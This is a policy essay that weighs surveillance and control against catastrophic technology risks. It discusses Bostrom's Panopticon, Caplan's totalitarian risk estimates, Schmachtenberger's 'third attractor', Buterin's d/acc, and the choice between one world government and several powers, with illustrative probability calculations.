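Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive and flags anything suspicious for an official, who watches the video and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officials for abuses. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how a government might use it.

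He estimates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if it cost $140 per person per year. That is about $1.1 trillion a year, or 38 cents a day per person, for the device, data, computing and officials' wages. He thinks it might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

Whether the system would be worth $1.1 trillion a year depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it. Suppose a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion people happens once in a thousand years on average, and the system prevents nine out of ten. It would then save about 1.1 million lives a year at roughly $1 million each, which is far less than American regulators are willing to spend to save a life. If the catastrophe happens once in a million years, each life saved would cost about $1 billion. These estimates include only the financial cost and leave out what it would be like to wear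 the tag.

Stronger control would also harm innocent people through false alarms. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, in a world of eight billion that means jailing 800,000 innocent people to stop 8,000 plotters. Even that ratio would require a test that caught every plotter and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. If the test wrongly flagged one in a thousand, eight million innocent people would go to prison.

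A worldwide system like this would take years to build, so waiting for a specific danger to appear could leave too little time. A blogger might explain how to misuse a new discovery within days of its publication. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it would be risky even if nobody intended to switch the rest on.

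### When the controllers are the danger

Bostrom does not claim that his remedies would be good overall. He warns that they could help despots survive rebellions, or let an intolerant majority control every part of life. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a small interest group captured it, the government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

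Governments have killed far more people than small groups have. Most estimates of deaths in China's famine of 1959 to 1961 range from 15 million to 45 million. Officials reported inflated harvest figures, the state took grain that villages needed, and people who told the truth risked punishment. A free press or an opposition party would probably have exposed the mistake sooner. The famine fell well short of Bostrom's threshold for a catastrophe, but it happened in one country. If a world government made a similar mistake, no neighbouring country could send food or take in refugees.

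Despotism could also last much longer than in the past. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a new leader took over, partly because the leaders could see that freer countries were doing better. A world government would remove that comparison, and better surveillance would make it harder for opponents to organise. Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He would raise this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lower it to 0.1 per cent if the number didn't fall at all. He admits that these figures are guesses, but they show that he thinks the risk depends heavily on whether independent countries remain.

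In a footnote, Bostrom describes a worse possibility. Rulers today usually lose by killing a large part of their own population, because it causes revolts and ruins the economy. Those restraints would weaken if AI police could suppress any revolt and robots could do the work. He adds that such rulers would also have less reason to kill, since their power would be secure and their country rich. Even so, people's safety would then depend on what their rulers wanted.

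Stronger control might also create more attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the number of people who want to destroy civilisation as fixed. He suggests that totalitarian rule produces some of them, so more surveillance could lead to more hatred and then to still more surveillance. His main example is fictional, so it can't show how common this is. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death.

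If oppression does create more attackers, the effect matters most when policing is already good. Suppose 8,000 people each attempt one attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past the police. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 8 per cent. If oppression doubles the number of attackers, that chance rises to about 15 per cent. The police would then have to halve each attacker's chance of success to bring the risk back to 8 per cent.

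There may be ways to make surveillance harder to abuse. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) accepts that surveillance is important for protecting people from fires, diseases and nuclear weapons, but doesn't want them to have to trust the authorities. He hopes that mathematics and physics can enforce limits on its use. For example, inspectors might confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. He says nobody yet knows how to build a whole surveillance system this way.

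In earlier notes, Nielsen was surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and America's National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, even though Apple alone knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. This is mildly encouraging, but those organisations operate in countries with courts, journalists and elections, and a world government might not have to answer to any of these.

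Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that a careful system built in calm times could prevent a careless one built in a panic. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. But after an attack, a frightened legislature could also make a careful system careless by removing its safeguards while leaving its cameras in place.

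### Schmachtenberger's third outcome

Schmachtenberger thinks the present course leads towards either chaotic breakdown or oppressive control. In Rebel Wisdom's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), he calls these "attractors", meaning conditions that a society tends to drift towards. The P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis* describes a trap in which people who fear collapse build stronger controls, and people who fear those controls weaken the protection against collapse.

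He is right that the dangers are linked, but he hasn't shown that these are the only likely outcomes. Some narrow controls have worked without leading to either. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without having to watch private citizens. But there were only a few manufacturers and they had substitutes to sell, so this success is weak evidence that similar controls would work on a weapon anyone could make at home.

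Schmachtenberger wants a "third attractor" that avoids both. According to Your Undivided Attention's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), he thinks it has to be the people themselves, comprehensively educated and supported by humane technology. He calls for a new cultural enlightenment that would make them wise enough to manage global risks.

A proposal like this needs to explain who would stop a person who was making a weapon and how they would find out, what would happen to a country that refused to take part, and how people would reverse a bad decision. The published summaries of his idea don't explain any of this. Online consultations, which Taiwan has used to help settle disputes such as how to regulate Uber, might be a small part of the answer. They help a society choose its rules, but somebody still has to enforce them.

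Even if better education and a kinder society dissuaded nine-tenths of the 8,000 potential attackers from using the bomb made from glass, metal and a battery, the remaining 800 could still destroy hundreds of cities. Schmachtenberger would therefore need some form of policing and a reason to think it would not become oppressive, or he would have to assume that no such invention is coming.

*Reality Check* (2025), published by the Civilization Research Institute, which he helped to found, argues that no past strategy offers a precedent for preventing both catastrophic risks and "control dystopias", and says the institute is still developing methods for designing new strategies. The paper is too pessimistic about Cold War agreements, which it says only moved the arms race from numbers of warheads to better missiles. Missiles did improve, but the world also has over 80 per cent fewer warheads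 than at the peak, partly because of treaties.

The third attractor is therefore a goal and not yet a plan, so nobody can judge whether it would work. It is still useful for testing other people's plans, because it requires each plan to deal with both dangers at once.

### Controlling a few essential things

Governments can also control a material or machine that an attacker must have, which is a much more modest measure than watching everybody. In the yearly-rate model, this mainly reduces the number of capable actors.

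Fissile material is the best example. According to Nielsen, Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, believed that someone who already had the material could easily make a crude bomb. If he was right, control of the material is the main thing keeping private groups from getting the bomb. It also barely restricts ordinary people's freedom, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to own plutonium. It fails against theft and against governments willing to defy inspectors, and it would fail more widely if somebody found a cheap way to enrich uranium.

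Synthetic DNA has many more legitimate users. Leaving its production to a few monitored companies, as Bostrom suggests, would reduce the number of capable actors. The companies could also report suspicious orders to the police, which would lower the share of attempts that nobody stops. Nielsen mentions encryption that lets a computer work on data it can't read. A company could use it to check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without exposing a customer's secret research. These controls fail if attackers can buy from a country with weaker rules, or if good synthesis machines become cheap and common.

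Controls on advanced computer chips limit how many organisations can train a leading AI model, but do much less to stop people from running a copy. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a chip-based system that might cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI machines would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down a particular company or political opponent.

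The all-or-nothing rule is a clever protection against abuse, but it makes the control hard to use. To stop one reckless developer, the three bodies would have to stop everyone, at enormous cost. Governments would probably hesitate until the danger was obvious, and by then an open-weight model might already be running on older machines without the control.

These examples suggest that a control threatens liberty less when few people have a good reason to use the thing it restricts. Controls on the ingredients of mass destruction would therefore threaten liberty more if those ingredients were in ordinary use.

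### Buying time

Temporary controls can be useful if people build defences in the meantime. Suppose a dangerous technique carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready in five years. The total risk is about 5.8 per cent. If a restriction keeps the technique out of reach for the first year while work on the defence continues, the risk falls to about 4.7 per cent. In the model, the delay temporarily lowers the number of capable actors. It does little to reduce the total risk if researchers waste the year, or if they can't start on the defence until they have studied the technique.

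Some controls delay the danger only briefly. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model for biology, chose not to train it on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. But they published the model, and Nielsen thinks others could almost certainly add the missing ability quickly by training it further. Legitimate researchers have a reason to do so, since some gene therapies use modified human viruses.

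People have to recognise a danger in advance to choose what to delay. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies so that society can avoid lines of research that lead towards disaster. This would reduce the need for surveillance, but a good map might also help attackers, much as Szilard's warnings would have done in Bostrom's story.

### Buterin's defensive programme

Buterin's broader aim is to make societies harder to hurt. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this approach "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster, without giving one authority control over everyone. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, more secure software, and encryption that lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else.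 He argues that people can stay free more easily in places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland.

Most of these technologies lower the chance that an attempt succeeds even if nobody stops the attacker. Clean air would also make a successful attack less severe. Filters work without identifying an attacker, so they also protect against accidents and natural diseases and are of little use to a despot.

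Fire safety shows that a society can pay for this kind of protection. Nielsen notes that by 2014 the United States was spending over $300 billion a year on it, including alarms, safer materials and building rules. That was nearly 2 per cent of GDP, a larger share than Bostrom's estimate for the Panopticon, and it didn't require people to wear cameras. But fires are common, so people could see which precautions worked. A city might be less willing to spend that much on protection against a pandemic that has never happened.

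The main gap in Buterin's programme is how to pay for defence. Nielsen points out that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has worked out how to get markets to reward protective technology. Someone who installs a filter protects visitors as well, but pays the full price. Governments could subsidise the filters, and Nielsen suggests they might also tax dangerous technologies, including some kinds of AI. Either measure would require a government with some power, so the programme can't be completely decentralised.

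It also fails where there is no good defence, and nobody knows how to make a city safe from a nuclear explosion. Some decentralised tools could also help attackers, because encryption that protects a dissident from the police also protects a plotter. If new technologies halved the chance that an attack succeeds but doubled the share of plots that the police miss, the risk would not change.

### Many powers or one

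Bostrom mentions that one superpower could provide enough global governance if it became strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This would probably make the world safer from war between great powers and from individuals in badly policed countries. If each of 190 countries has an independent 99 per cent chance of policing a dangerous technology well enough, the chance that all of them do is only 15 per cent. A single authority could set one standard and enforce it everywhere.

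A single world power would not completely remove the danger of war. Rival factions might fight for control of the only government that mattered, and its weapons would still exist. According to Bostrom, the plotters in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev had all three of the briefcases used to authorise a Soviet nuclear launch. The struggle to create a single power could also be the most dangerous stage, because other nuclear states would have a strong reason to resist while they still could.

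The comparison is nearly reversed for despotism. Suppose a government has a 10 per cent chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny. With one world government, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone falls under tyranny. With five equal powers whose fates are independent, the chance that all five become tyrannies is one in 100,000. On average, the same share of humanity ends up under tyranny in both worlds, but with five powers some people almost always remain free. Those people can take in refugees, show that another way of life is possible and perhaps help to end the tyranny.

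Several governments could become despotic together, because they can buy the same surveillance technology, copy each other's laws and react to the same attack. Rivalry also gives them reasons to watch their citizens for spies. Even so, having several powers protects much better against worldwide despotism than having one, though a single power would probably protect better against an easily made weapon. Several powers could get part of both benefits by sharing strict controls on a few materials and governing everything else separately. Whether that would be enough depends on which technologies people invent.

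### How much safety is worth

Suppose everyone agreed that a proposed system of control would cut the chance of catastrophe this century from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, but would add a 3 per cent chance of permanent despotism. Leaving aside the everyday loss of privacy, the system would be worth having if permanent despotism were less than about 2.7 times as bad as the catastrophe, but no experiment can measure how much worse it would be.

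Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept the system, because the catastrophe could kill more than a billion of them. Someone who cares as much about later generations might refuse it, because humanity could recover within a century or two from losing 15 per cent of its population, but a permanent despotism would never end. If the catastrophe might lead to extinction, however, that person might accept the system too.

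People also differ over how much the everyday loss of privacy matters. Some would hardly notice a camera they had worn since childhood. Others think people under constant observation are not free, even if no official ever misuses the recordings. The burden would also be uneven, since political dissidents and unpopular minorities have more to fear from surveillance than people the government likes.

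The same disagreement exists between countries. If one nation's voters choose privacy and accept a higher risk of a pandemic, they also impose that risk on countries that chose differently. If the other countries force surveillance on them, those voters lose the right to decide how they are governed.
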